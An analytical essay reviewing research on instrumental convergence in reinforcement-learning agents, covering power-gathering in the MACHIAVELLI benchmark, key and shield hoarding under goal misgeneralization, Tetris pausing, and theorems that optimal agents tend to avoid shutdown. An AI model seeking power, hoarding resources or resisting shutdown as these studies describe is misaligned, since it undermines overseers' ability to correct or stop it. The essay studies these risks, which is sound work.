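In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) trained a language model from the OLMo-3 family with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check. They used a benchmark to measure how often the model showed instrumental behaviour, such as self-preservation or resource acquisition. The rate was 25.0 per cent before this training, rose to 46.1 per cent around step 200, and ended at 11.8 per cent. In preliminary tests of a larger model, the rate fell from about 36 to 22 per cent between the start and the end. The judges who scored the answers agreed only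 moderately, so the exact rates are uncertain.

A defender could attribute the rise to training on outcomes and the fall to training tasks that offered little use for power. Either explanation might be true, but this curve can't support a view that would have fit any curve. The result does count against the simpler, bolder claim that more training on outcomes steadily produces more instrumental behaviour.

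The same reasoning limits what ramp-locking can show. Suppose someone thinks two views are equally likely. The first is that training on outcomes generally teaches agents to secure useful things. The second is that it teaches only narrow tricks, in games that suit those tricks. If ramp-locking had a 90 per cent chance of appearing under the first view and an 80 per cent chance under the second, seeing it should raise their confidence in the first from 50 per cent to about 53. Seeing similar behaviour in another game of the same kind would add even less, because the two results would depend on many of the same things.

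### What would count against it

The thesis is testable only if its defenders say before training what is useful and how much an agent must give up to get it. They can work this out in a small game, as with the mills and apples, or measure it by giving some agents a resource and withholding it from others. If well-trained agents then kept ignoring a resource that was easy to get and would clearly raise their return, this would count against the claim that training on outcomes reliably finds useful means.

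One hide-and-seek variant comes close. Hiders could eat a food pellet while hidden, and a new pellet would then appear elsewhere in a central square. To eat steadily, they had to enclose the whole square in a fort of eight long boxes. They learned to do this when the square was a fifth as wide as the arena, and learned it in a third of the time when it was a sixth as wide. When it was a quarter as wide, they ignored the food and built a small fort to hide in.

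The wall around the largest square would have been only 25 per cent longer than the one the hiders had learned to build. Perhaps eight boxes could not make a fort that size, in which case the small fort was the right choice. If they could, the hiders left useful material unused because they had not learned to use it in training. Asking a person to try to build the larger fort from the same boxes within the time limit would help show which explanation is right.

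Gathering useless things would count against a different part of the thesis. A hider that locked ramps when no seeker could climb, or an agent that fired at rivals that could neither fire nor eat, would not be acting on what was useful in its current situation. It might have learned the habit where it was useful, and it might still be dangerous, but one could no longer predict its behaviour by working out what would help it.

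The claim about a wide range of goals could be false even if every individual case held. If a researcher drew a thousand rewards at random for the hide-and-seek arena, and the best policy for 950 of them left the ramps alone, then ramps would be useful only for hiding and a few other things. The comparison of novelty-seeking agents in that arena was a small step toward testing many rewards this way.

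### Changing the reward and keeping the world

In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues changed the reward to remove an agent's incentive to prolong an episode. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes their small grid worlds, in which an agent can step on a button to make the game last longer. Their reward pays less when an agent keeps choosing games of the same length. They scored the agents' neutrality about length as

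−Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l)

where Pr(L = l) is the chance that the game lasts l steps and the sum runs over the available lengths. With two lengths available, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1, one that picks the longer game 90 per cent of the time scores about 0.47, and one that always picks the same length scores 0. The trained agents came close to the best possible scores for both neutrality and usefulness, the measure of how well they did their task.

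An agent that can prolong its own episode does not necessarily learn to favour doing so. This supports LeCun's point that designers can change the objective, but it is only weak evidence against instrumental convergence, because Cullen and colleagues designed the reward to have this effect. Their example does not show how common such rewards are.

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that work together, so the objection about zero-sum games does not apply. They added a term to the training objective to regulate power. The resulting agents showed less powerful behaviour than agents trained on the task reward alone, and avoided catastrophic events when one agent in the group departed from its policy. On its own, the drop in power is weak evidence that the task reward had encouraged agents to seek it, because penalising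 a behaviour can reduce it whether or not the task reward encouraged it.

A calculation in a maze comes closer to covering the range of goals that the thesis is about. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) put two agents in a maze of 31 cells and gave each its own random rewards for standing in different cells. Neither agent gained anything directly from the other's loss. The researchers rated each position by its POWER, which is roughly the future return an agent could expect from there, averaged over many randomly drawn rewards. Harris explains earlier in the series that a dead end has low POWER because it is far from most of the cells that might turn out to be rewarding. For a far-sighted agent, the centre of the maze has the most POWER.

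Harris and simonsdsuo worked out the best policies for one agent, froze them, and worked out the second agent's best responses. With a discount factor of 0.99, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.32 when they could pass through each other, so positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other even though their goals were unrelated. When the agents could not share a cell, the correlation was about −0.45, and the second agent's best positions were those from which it could soon trap the first in a dead-end corridor.

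This effect depended on how far ahead the agents looked. Being able to block the corridor became valuable fairly abruptly, at discount factors somewhere above 0.9. At a discount factor of 0.1, forbidding the agents to share a cell reduced the conflict, from −0.54 to −0.45, because both did better by keeping out of each other's way. Harris also noted that the option to block was valuable, but that the second agent did better by keeping its freedom of movement than by standing in the corridor's mouth to block it.

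In the maze, a position that threatened the other agent was useful on average across many goals, even though there was no lock or beam, no reward for blocking, and no zero-sum scoring. This is some evidence against all three complaints. It doesn't show whether trained agents would learn to seek such a position, because Harris and simonsdsuo calculated the best policies exactly instead of training networks to find them. The first agent also never adapted to the second, which probably made it easier to trap.

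### The MACHIAVELLI benchmark

Pan, Chan and colleagues built the MACHIAVELLI benchmark in 2023 to measure how much power agents gain and how much harm they cause while pursuing points. It contains 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenarios, in which the player reads a passage and chooses what to do next. Labels record the effects of each action other than the points it earns, so a researcher can train an agent on points alone and still measure how much power it gains.

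Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained a separate agent for 50,000 steps on each of ten of the benchmark's 30 test games. They also trained agents with an "artificial conscience" from the 2023 work, a language model that predicts whether an action is immoral, harmful or power-seeking. During training, it lowers the estimated value of actions it scores above a threshold. Power here is the total, over a playthrough, of four quantities: physical energy, money, social influence and effects on other characters' well-being.

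| Agent | Share of available points | Power | Harm to others | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points | 29.7% | 163.7 | 176.6 | 162.1 |
| Trained on points with artificial conscience | 27.7% | 106.3 | 106.3 | 105.7 |
| Language model, not trained on the games | 12.8% | 101.0 | 97.9 | 103.6 |

The last three columns are scaled so that random play scores 100. Training on points raised power by nearly two-thirds, but the agents seem to have needed very little of the extra power. Agents with a conscience kept about 89 per cent of the improvement in points over random play but only about 10 per cent of the extra power. Their score fell by 2 percentage points in total, and the penalty on power may account for only part of that, because the conscience also penalised harm and immorality.

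This counts against the objection's first premise, because the agents could apparently have scored almost as many points without most of the power they gathered. The first good strategy that training found may have involved gathering power, with nothing in the reward to steer the agent towards a gentler one. That would also fit LeCun's view that a simple extra term can prevent a good deal of bad behaviour.

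Mujtaba and colleagues also tried to restrain agents already trained on points. They steered each agent away from one attribute, such as killing or gaining money, by giving a classifier for that attribute half the weight in each choice. These agents' average power fell to 96.4, but their average share of points fell to 15.6 per cent. As with red's logs, restricting a finished policy reduced performance far more than training a new one under the restriction. Part of the loss probably came from the method, since half the weight in each choice went to something other than points.

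Every kind of violation rose along with power, from spying (130) to trespassing (197), so the rise in power is also less specific than it looks. Because scores add up over a playthrough, an agent that kept its character alive longer would tend to score higher on all of them. Length alone can explain the difference only if the agents with a conscience earned nearly as many points in much shorter playthroughs. Dividing each score by the number of scenarios would show whether it does.

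Another difficulty is that the games' writers decided what earns points. If a story awards points for becoming rich or influential, the agent is rewarded directly for acquisition, much as OpenAI Five was for collecting gold. Researchers could test for this by keeping the stories but replacing the points with rewards for reaching randomly chosen scenes, then training a new agent on each reward. If most of those agents still gathered more power per scenario than random play, the writers' choice of what to reward could not explain the result.

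## Do acquisitive habits carry over to new levels and tasks?

Some agents carry acquisitive habits over to new levels of the same game. In the clearest case, an agent that had learned to collect keys where they were scarce kept collecting them where half were useless. There is much less evidence about new tasks in a familiar world, or about different games with unfamiliar objects. A habit could survive one of these changes but not another. For example, red in the river game might gather surplus logs on every board with a river, but stop once it was rewarded for reaching a hill instead, and never pick up a coin in a game where coins buy bridges. Only gathering across different games would support the claim that training gives agents a general tendency to acquire resources.

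### Collecting keys that open nothing

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) adapted a maze game to make Keys and Chests. When the agent reaches a key, it goes into an inventory shown in the top right corner of the screen. When the agent reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and one key disappears. The agent is rewarded for each chest it opens, but not for collecting keys.

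The agent trained on procedurally generated mazes, which a program builds from random seeds, with twice as many chests as keys. It was then tested, without further training, on mazes with twice as many keys as chests. Every key was useful in the training mazes, so an agent that collected every key and opened chests along the way did well. In a test maze with ten keys and five chests, five of the keys are useless. The agent still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The extra keys gave no reward, and the detours lowered its discounted return by delaying that chest.

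This is a clearer case of hoarding than AlphaStar's workers, because the number of chests determines exactly how many keys the agent needs. The extra keys also can't be explained as insurance, since a key always opens a chest and the agent loses keys only by using them.

Langosco and colleagues' evidence for hoarding is their description of what the agent did. They did not report how many keys it collected. They plotted its average return, which was much lower in the test mazes than in the training mazes, but this alone would not establish hoarding, because the two kinds of maze may offer different amounts of reward and an agent can also score badly by getting lost.

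Part of that description suggests that the agent responded to how keys looked rather than to what they were for. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the keys displayed in its own inventory, leaving chests unopened. An agent that collected keys to open chests would have no reason to do this, because it already held those keys. This resembles the log-collecting reflex in the river game. Because chests were common during training, keys had probably seldom piled up in the inventory, and the agent may have had little practice at ignoring them there.

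Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning an agent stays competent in a new setting but appears to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. They suggest that the agent learned the goal of collecting keys instead of opening chests because collecting keys gave more frequent successes and the two went together in training.

### Choosing levels that expose the habit

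Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the game on a 13-by-13 grid and tested how to correct the habit. Most of their training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, which gave an agent little reason to stop collecting keys. The rest were key-rich levels, with 10 keys and 3 chests, which exposed the habit. An episode ended when the agent opened three chests or after 128 steps. They varied the share of key-rich levels in training, then tested every agent on key-rich levels.

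Under ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed mixture, the habit persisted until key-rich levels made up around 10 per cent of the levels. An invented level shows why a smaller share might not be enough. Suppose one agent opens the level's three chests at steps 15, 30 and 45, while a hoarder collects all ten keys first and opens the chests at steps 80, 95 and 110. With the study's discount factor of 0.999, the first agent's return is about 2.91 and the hoarder's is about 2.73. If one training level in 100 is like this, hoarding lowers the average return per level by about 0.002. At one level in ten, the loss is about 0.018, which gives training a stronger signal against hoarding.

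An agent's regret on a level is the best possible return minus the return it actually gets, which is about 0.18 for the hoarder here. Instead of drawing levels at random, a training program can search for levels where the agent's regret is high and use them more often. A hoarder should have high regret where keys are plentiful, so the program should select those levels often and expose the habit. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy that nearly minimises its worst-case regret also gets nearly the best possible return under any mixture of levels. A policy that nearly maximises its average return can keep the wrong habit if the levels that expose it are rare enough.

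In practice, the correction depended on how well the program could measure regret. For one set of tests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated the best possible return on each level by comparing 21,600 orders in which an agent could collect keys and open chests. Their most flexible method used this best return to choose levels, and edited those levels slightly to produce similar ones. It performed well at every nonzero share of key-rich levels they tested, down to one in 100,000.

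The same method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible return from the highest return any agent had achieved on the level. With only three chests on a key-rich level, agents were unlikely to get a high return by chance. If every attempt so far has been slow, the estimated regret for a hoarding agent is small, so the program does not prioritize repeating the level.

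Abdel Sadek and colleagues also recorded the average number of keys agents carried on the key-rich levels. This measures hoarding directly, because an agent can never use more than three keys on those levels. Agents carried more keys under the training conditions in which they earned lower returns. This supports the 2022 description, although an agent may pick up a few surplus keys just because they lie on its route.

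Conversely, agents trained only on key-rich levels did not reach high returns where keys were scarce, which suggests that they had adapted just as narrowly to plentiful keys.

The key-collecting habit was about as hard to correct as one that was not acquisitive. In another of the study's games, a mouse learned to run to the corner where its cheese usually lay, and ordinary training again needed around 10 per cent of levels to have the cheese elsewhere to correct the habit. In a third game, where the mouse could follow a dish instead of the cheese that usually sat on it, separating the two in 1 per cent of levels was enough.

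### Shields after the monsters have gone

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar surplus in Monster Gridworld, a game on a 14-by-14 board that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent receives a reward of 1 for picking up an apple and −1 for running into a monster without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The agent can hold up to ten shields, but they have no use once it has destroyed all the monsters.

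Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them during training. In 200-step tests, they often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields, which meant they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps picked up shields at only roughly the same rate as an agent moving at random once the monsters were gone.

This is better evidence than the return from Keys and Chests, because Shah and colleagues counted the shields and knew how many an agent would pick up by accident. They averaged the results over eight trained agents for each episode length, with 100 test episodes per agent. The habit was only partial, since the agents trained on short episodes still collected some apples. Throughout training, these agents had earned reward for apples but never for shields, so their experience contained enough information to tell the two apart.

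The rules and starting board were the same in training and testing, but the agents made their own shields useless by fighting well for longer than they had in training. A strategy-game agent could reveal a habit in the same way, for example by continuing to build workers after it had secured a win.

A habit can also outlast its usefulness during training itself. In Shah and colleagues' Tree Gridworld, an agent earns 1 for each tree it chops, the board holds up to ten trees, and the game never resets. The chance that a new tree appears depends on the number standing, n, as follows:

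0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11

The chance of a tree regrowing is about 29 per cent with nine trees standing, about 9 per cent with one, and one in a million with none. At first the agent chopped so clumsily that getting faster always brought more reward. It kept getting faster until it was stripping most boards bare, and then went through a long period with almost no reward. Eventually it learned to leave trees alone when six or fewer remained. In runs where an empty board could never regrow, the agent never recovered.

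The agent is rewarded for harvesting trees, as it is for collecting apples in Gathering, so this is over-harvesting rather than hoarding. It still shows that continued training can correct an acquisitive habit, provided the agent's mistakes leave it able to learn from them.

### CoinRun and habits that acquire nothing

Habits unrelated to acquisition carry over in much the same way. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels with the coin always at the right end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

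Such an agent still collects many coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way, and it got the coin on 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A program that only moved right, with random jumps, got the coin on 55.50 per cent, so the trained agent's score is weak evidence of a habit of seeking coins. The agent may owe its small advantage to avoiding enemies and getting stuck less often.

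Shah and colleagues ran a more direct check by making the coin invisible. An agent trained with the coin at the end of each level earned almost the same reward whether or not it could see it. Hiding resources would be a useful check too, because an agent that crosses a board full of logs will pick some up even if it is indifferent to them.

"Running to the end" could mean heading for the end wall or just moving right. To find out which the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. However, the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest estimates when the agent was beside the wall. A visible coin made no discernible difference to those estimates.

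Two parts of the same agent had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so there is no single answer to what the agent valued. The same may be true of the key collector. Comparing its critic's estimates with and without a useless key in view would show whether the critic overvalued keys or the error was only in the agent's actions.

Colour can be a substitute too. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. In all these games, agents pursued something that had accompanied reward in training, such as a colour, a key or the right-hand side, where the coin had always been. Keys and Chests is therefore weak evidence that training favours acquisition in particular, because the keys' association with reward explains why agents collected them.

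More varied training reduced the error. In Langosco and colleagues' version of CoinRun, placing the coin at random in only 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in tests. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough for agents to find it anywhere.

This kind of variety works because it breaks the link between reward and whatever the agent learned to pursue in its place. Across many different games, the reward will not always be on the right or always be yellow. But if most of those games require resources, gathering them will still usually coincide with reward. Variety could then remove narrow habits and leave a broad acquisitive one, which is why Ngo and colleagues worried about training across many tasks. Correcting that habit would require games in which resources are available but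 useless, just as correcting the key habit required levels with too many keys.

### Hide-and-seek agents on new tasks

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* describes five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions as the original hide-and-seek game. The researchers retrained hide-and-seek agents on each task and compared them with agents that had no earlier training and agents that had earlier been rewarded for novelty.

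| Task | What the agent had to do | How earlier hide-and-seek training affected results |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Predict how many of six boxes had gone left or right behind walls | Slightly worse than novelty training |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it had to discover | Slightly better than both alternatives |
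| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter round a cylinder | Same final reward as no earlier training, but slightly slower learning |

Most surprisingly, earlier training did not help the agents build shelters, even though hiders had spent millions of games building them. The researchers think the agents reused what they had learned about recognising objects and places, but could not easily reuse whole skills.

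They also retrained agents saved at each of the six stages of hide-and-seek. On lock and return, agents from later stages did better, and those from the last stage scored 20 per cent higher than those from the first. On the two building tasks, agents from all stages did about equally well, including those from the first stage, before any tool use. At object counting, first-stage agents were much better than agents from any later stage.

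These tests measured how well agents could learn a skill, not whether they tended to lock things or keep them from others. Two of the tasks reward locking directly, with 5 points for each box locked as required and a penalty of 5 for unlocking one. All five tasks involve a single agent, so there is no rival to deny anything to.

The method would have hidden such a tendency anyway. Before retraining, the researchers reset each network's final layer, which turns its computations into actions, to random values. An agent with a strong habit of locking ramps would have lost at least part of it before the first test began. To look for the habit, one could leave the network intact and count locked ramps in a task where locking them earns nothing. Sequential lock would be a good choice, because it is the only task with ramps and the agent needs them to get from room to room.

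In a separate experiment, Baker and colleagues put their hide-and-seek agents into larger games without retraining them. The agents had trained with two ramps, up to three hiders and up to nine boxes. The hiders' reward fell only gradually as the number of ramps rose to four or the number of hiders rose to six, and it was even steadier with extra boxes.

The results with extra ramps are the closest these experiments come to showing denial on new levels. If hiders had locked two ramps and ignored the rest, their reward might have fallen more sharply, because seekers could often have climbed in with a spare one. But the researchers reported only reward, and the hiders could have coped in another way, perhaps by building better shelters. Even if hiders had locked four ramps, it would be unclear whether they did so out of habit or as a sensible response to the danger, because seekers could still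 climb.

### When the reward pays for a means

The rewards in Keys and Chests were correct, but the agent generalised badly from them. An agent can also treat a means as an end because its reward function rewards the means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state example to show how badly even a small reward for the means can distort the result.

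The agent starts in a common state, where it earns 0. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε. If it does, it reaches the instrumental goal, where every step costs 1. From there it can move to the terminal goal, which earns a large reward M and leads back to the common state, or it can stay where it is. The agent should maximise its average reward per step. The best policy is to keep moving, which earns an average of

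ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε)

Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. A full circuit takes about 102 steps, of which 100 are spent trying to leave the common state, and the average reward is about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designers mistakenly give a reward of 5 for each step at the instrumental goal instead of a penalty of 1. Under this faulty reward, an agent that keeps moving averages about 1.03 per step, while an agent that stays at the instrumental goal averages 5. The best policy for the faulty reward is therefore to stay there forever, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. Any reward above about 0.99 for the instrumental goal, roughly 1 per cent of the reward for the terminal goal, has the same effect.

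Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result for this example. Let r be the true reward in a state and V the state's long-run value, which includes the reward it is likely to lead to later. They consider faulty rewards that are equivalent to the mixture

(1 − β)r + βV

where β is above 0 and at most 1. Even if β is small, the best policy for the faulty reward gets stuck at the instrumental goal once M is large enough and ε small enough. They expect similar trouble elsewhere if the most rewarding states are hard to revisit, while some state on the way to them is easy to revisit but earns little itself.

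Designers can introduce this error by adding shaped rewards for progress. Learning a reward function from people's choices can also introduce it. Suppose someone watches two short clips of play and prefers the one that ends beside a key, because the key will soon be useful. A common learning method is based on the assumption that people judge clips only by reward already earned, so it assigns reward to standing beside a key. In the simplest case, where every choice is between two single moves from the same place, the learned reward matches the value of each state, apart from a constant.

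Marklund and colleagues cite a real case from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which earlier researchers had trained an agent on a learned reward function that gave credit for states likely to lead to reward. The agent had to cross a ladder to get a key and complete the level, which would end the game. Instead, it climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. Staying there earned learned reward at every step, while finishing would have earned the real reward only once. In Private Eye, another agent paced back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch the suspect.

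The ladder agent and the key collector could look alike to an observer, since both linger over something that is useful only as a step towards a goal. The difference is that the ladder agent scored well on the reward it was trained on and the key collector scored badly. Training on more varied levels should help the key collector, but it would not help the ladder agent if the faulty reward favours ladders on every level.

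The same error could produce a kind of termination avoidance. Marklund and colleagues imagine a person whose goal is for the agent to shut down. If the learned reward function gives reward for steps towards shutting down, the agent can keep collecting it for as long as it stays on, so it has an incentive never to finish. It would then be staying on for the reward itself rather than as a means to another goal. They offer this as a possibility and report no agent that did it.

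### An experiment with unfamiliar resources

None of these experiments tested whether agents gather unfamiliar objects in a different game. Generated worlds such as DeepMind's XLand, where a program varies the layout and goals, would suit such a test. The program would also need to vary what each object does, so that agents could not learn a fixed rule for each kind of object.

Researchers could train one group of agents in worlds where reaching the goal usually requires stored objects, such as keys, planks or fuel. A second group would train in worlds with the same objects and layouts but goals that never require the objects. Both groups would earn reward only for reaching the goal. The researchers would then test both groups in unseen worlds, some with familiar objects and some with new ones. The second group is a control, because agents might pick up objects for reasons unrelated to their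 use, such as a tendency to walk towards anything brightly coloured.

The test worlds would need useful and useless objects of both kinds. The table shows what different explanations predict for the first group.

| Objects in the test world | Habit tied to familiar objects | Works out what is useful | Gathers objects in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and useful | Gathers | Gathers | Gathers |
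| Familiar but useless | Gathers | Ignores | Gathers |
| New and useful | Ignores | Gathers | Gathers |
| New and useless | Ignores | Ignores | Gathers |

The last row would be the most informative. Agents that gather new objects with no use would show a broader habit than the key collector's, especially if the second group ignored the same objects. For a fair test, agents would need a way to learn what an object does, such as a few practice attempts that they can remember. Otherwise an agent might sensibly collect a strange object in case it was useful.

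Researchers should record how many objects the agent carries beyond the number it could still use, and how far it goes out of its way to get them. Counting objects at the end of an episode would not be enough, because an agent might gather 20 and use them all. Repeating some runs with the objects invisible to the agent would show how many it picks up by accident. Researchers should also check that the agent can still reach its goal in the new world, since an agent that wanders because it cannot find the goal may collect many objects along the way.

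They would also need many different test worlds. Running 20 episodes in each of 50 new worlds would give a much better idea of how widely the habit extends than running 1,000 episodes in one, which would measure gathering precisely in that world but give little evidence about others.

A similar design could test for denial. One group of agents would train against rivals that can use the objects, and another against rivals that cannot. Both groups would then enter new worlds where the rivals visibly cannot use any of the objects and the agents have no use for them either. If only the first group still hid the objects or locked them away, it would have carried denial into a setting where denial no longer helps.

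## Do theories of power-seeking predict what trained agents do?

Mathematical work on power-seeking supports the prediction that ideal agents would, under most possible rewards, avoid states that cut off their options. It is much less useful for predicting what a particular trained agent will do, because that agent has one reward and may have learned to pursue it badly.

### Counting rewards on a small graph

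*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* treats a decision process as a graph in which each state of the world is a point and each action is an arrow from one state to the next. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent receives that number for each step it spends there.

Consider a graph with five states. From Start, the agent can go to Off, where it stays forever, or to Hall. From Hall, it must go to Left or Right, where it also stays forever. If the goal is to maximize long-run average reward, the rewards at Start and Hall make no difference, because the agent passes through each at most once. The best choice is whichever of Off, Left and Right has the highest reward.

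There are 120 ways to place five different rewards on the five states. Off has the highest reward of the three resting places in 40 of them, so the agent should shut itself down in those 40 and carry on in the other 80. The sizes of the rewards don't matter. In any of those 40 arrangements, swapping Off's reward with Left's or Right's makes that room the best choice, so the agent should go to Hall instead. Each arrangement that favours Off therefore has two partners that favour carrying on. With nine rooms instead of two, Off would be best in one arrangement in ten.

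Turner and colleagues proved general versions of this argument. Suppose a Pac-Man player will be caught by a ghost if it goes left, but the maze to the right is open. Going left leads to one game-over screen, while going right keeps thousands of other long-run outcomes within reach. Most arrangements of rewards therefore favour going right, although hardly any of them resemble the game's own score. The result about shutdown assumes that the agent maximises long-run average reward. If it maximised only the next step's reward, it would compare Off with Hall, and half the arrangements would favour each.

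They also defined a measure of power, which Harris and simonsdsuo later used in their maze. The POWER of a state s is

(1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

where V(s) is the best possible return from s, R(s) is the reward at s itself, and the average covers many reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes a reward that the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front converts the return into a reward per step. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, Off has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. Hall has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

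A state with more POWER is not always the better choice. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between a state with a POWER of 0.75 and one with a POWER of 0.67. The higher-POWER state is the right choice for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because for the others it is a detour.

### One reward and an imperfect learner

A game agent has one reward function, which its designers know. If they put the highest reward on Off, the agent should go to Off, and the 80 arrangements that favour carrying on are irrelevant. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count gives every arrangement equal weight, although designers may be more likely to choose some than others. When the reward is known, it is simpler to work out the best policy directly, as with the mills and the stalling rule.

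Long-run averages also ignore delay. A thousand-step detour doesn't lower an agent's average reward if it will collect rewards forever afterwards. The shutdown result therefore can't establish whether a hider with 96 steps to prepare should use 20 of them on a ramp.

Another difficulty is that an option is useful only to an agent that can find it. An appendix to the paper describes a state with an astronomical number of available actions, only two of which lead to extra outcomes. An ideal agent has more power there than in a simpler state nearby. An agent that learns by trial and error has more power in the simpler state, because it will almost certainly never find those two actions. The StarCraft II agent that hid its buildings had similarly learned none of the game's many ways to win.

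Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, studied ideal agents with a single known reward, which is closer to a game agent's situation. Their agent has a budget that rises and falls with its rewards, and it must stop if the budget reaches zero. In their running example, the agent is an assistant with one answer left to give and a budget of 10. A moderate answer has an expected reward of 7. An extreme answer has an expected reward of 4.5, because it carries a 5 per cent chance of losing 100. But the agent can't lose more than the 10 it has, so the extreme answer is worth 9 to it and the moderate one 8.

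The same agent should choose the safest answer when it has a low budget and many answers left to give, because it would lose all its later rewards if it stopped. Whether it acts to survive depends on its budget and the time left, even though its reward function never changes. A game agent with one life left might likewise play safe early in an episode and gamble near the end.

### Does the theorem explain a paused game?

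Pausing a game looks like a good example of keeping options open, because a player can resume a paused game but not a lost one. Suppose a Tetris player will lose on the next piece whatever it does. Playing on leads to the game-over screen, while pausing lets the player either stay paused forever or resume and lose. If only the long-run average reward matters, pausing first never hurts, since the player can still resume. Staying paused forever is best in half of all possible arrangements of rewards, those in which the paused screen has a higher reward than the game-over screen.

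Turner and colleagues proved that optimal agents tend not to settle in any one particular state when they could settle in others. If a player could stay on the paused screen forever or settle in any of nine other states, staying paused would be best in one in ten ways of distributing rewards among those ten states. By this theorem, a temporary pause is therefore more likely to be optimal than a permanent one when the game can continue.

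These counts also depend on what qualifies as a separate state. In the Pac-Man example, the game-over screen shows the final position, so different endings are different states. If the last Tetris piece could land in five places, each producing a different final screen, staying paused would be best in one arrangement in six instead of one in two, even though the player's situation would be the same.

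The theorem doesn't explain why Murphy's program paused Tetris and Bubble Bobble. The program had one fixed objective, and pausing probably scored well on it. Likewise, the stalling rule can explain why a trained agent pauses when it is about to lose, without reference to other reward functions.

### Training that designers can redirect

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents choose the best policy and instead considers whether changing the reward can redirect what training produces. Suppose each reward that leads training to outcome A has n rearrangements that lead to outcomes in a larger set B, with no rearrangement counted twice. Then at least n times as many arrangements of the reward lead to B as to A.

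The argument does not require the agent to seek high reward. In a version of Pac-Man where the player can end up with a ghost, a cherry or an apple, the three rewards are 10, 5 and 0. An agent that always picks the highest reward chooses the ghost in two of the six possible arrangements, and so does an agent that always picks the lowest. The argument fails for an agent that goes to the ghost whatever the rewards are, because changing the rewards cannot redirect it.

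It also matters whether rewards are attached to moves or to later outcomes. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts at the top of a ladder with five possible moves. An agent that considers only the rewards on those moves will climb down in one out of five reward arrangements. If the other four moves were fatal, most arrangements of rewards on moves would lead the agent to its death, while most arrangements of rewards on later outcomes would lead it down the ladder.

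Turner and Tadepalli consider whether training would produce agents that leave the game's first room. Far more screens are outside the room than inside it, so an ideal agent rewarded for its final screen would leave under most ways of assigning rewards to screens. However, a standard deep Q-network doesn't explore well enough to learn how to leave, so it would stay in the room whatever the reward.

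They next imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, with a positive reward for each kind of item the agent holds at the end. They reason that if the trained agent stays in the first room with a key, the key must be worth more than the sword further on, so swapping the two values should send the agent to get the sword. But an agent that can carry both should leave the first room under either arrangement, because a key and a sword together are worth more than a key alone. They expect Go-Explore, an algorithm built for games with rare rewards, to be even easier to redirect.

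From this they predict that better training methods will produce more agents that keep their options open, across a range of rewards. The prediction is based on what each algorithm can reach. One could test it by using each algorithm to train agents on 200 random sets of item values and counting how often they finish outside the first room. For a single reward, better training can have the opposite effect, as when better networks stopped stalling in Atari Tennis.

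### Goals that fit the training

Designers do not choose rewards at random, and agents do not always learn the goal they were rewarded for. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to allow for both. They considered every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In CoinRun, for example, some of these functions reward reaching the coin and others reward reaching the end of the level.

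They then put the agent in a new situation with a shutdown action. The agent can now reach states it never visited in training, so rearranging the rewards on those states doesn't change how good its training behaviour was. Suppose there are n states that the agent could keep returning to. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the shutdown state's reward with the reward of any of these n states produces a goal that favours staying on. Therefore, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown, or at least 90 per cent when n is 9.

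This result assumes that the agent has learned a goal, that it cares enough about later rewards, that none of the states it saw in training can be reached from the new situation, and that rewards are never negative. The last condition matters because in this model the shutdown state gives its reward only once, while the other states can give theirs repeatedly. If every state gave a reward of −1 per visit, the agent would do best to shut down at once.

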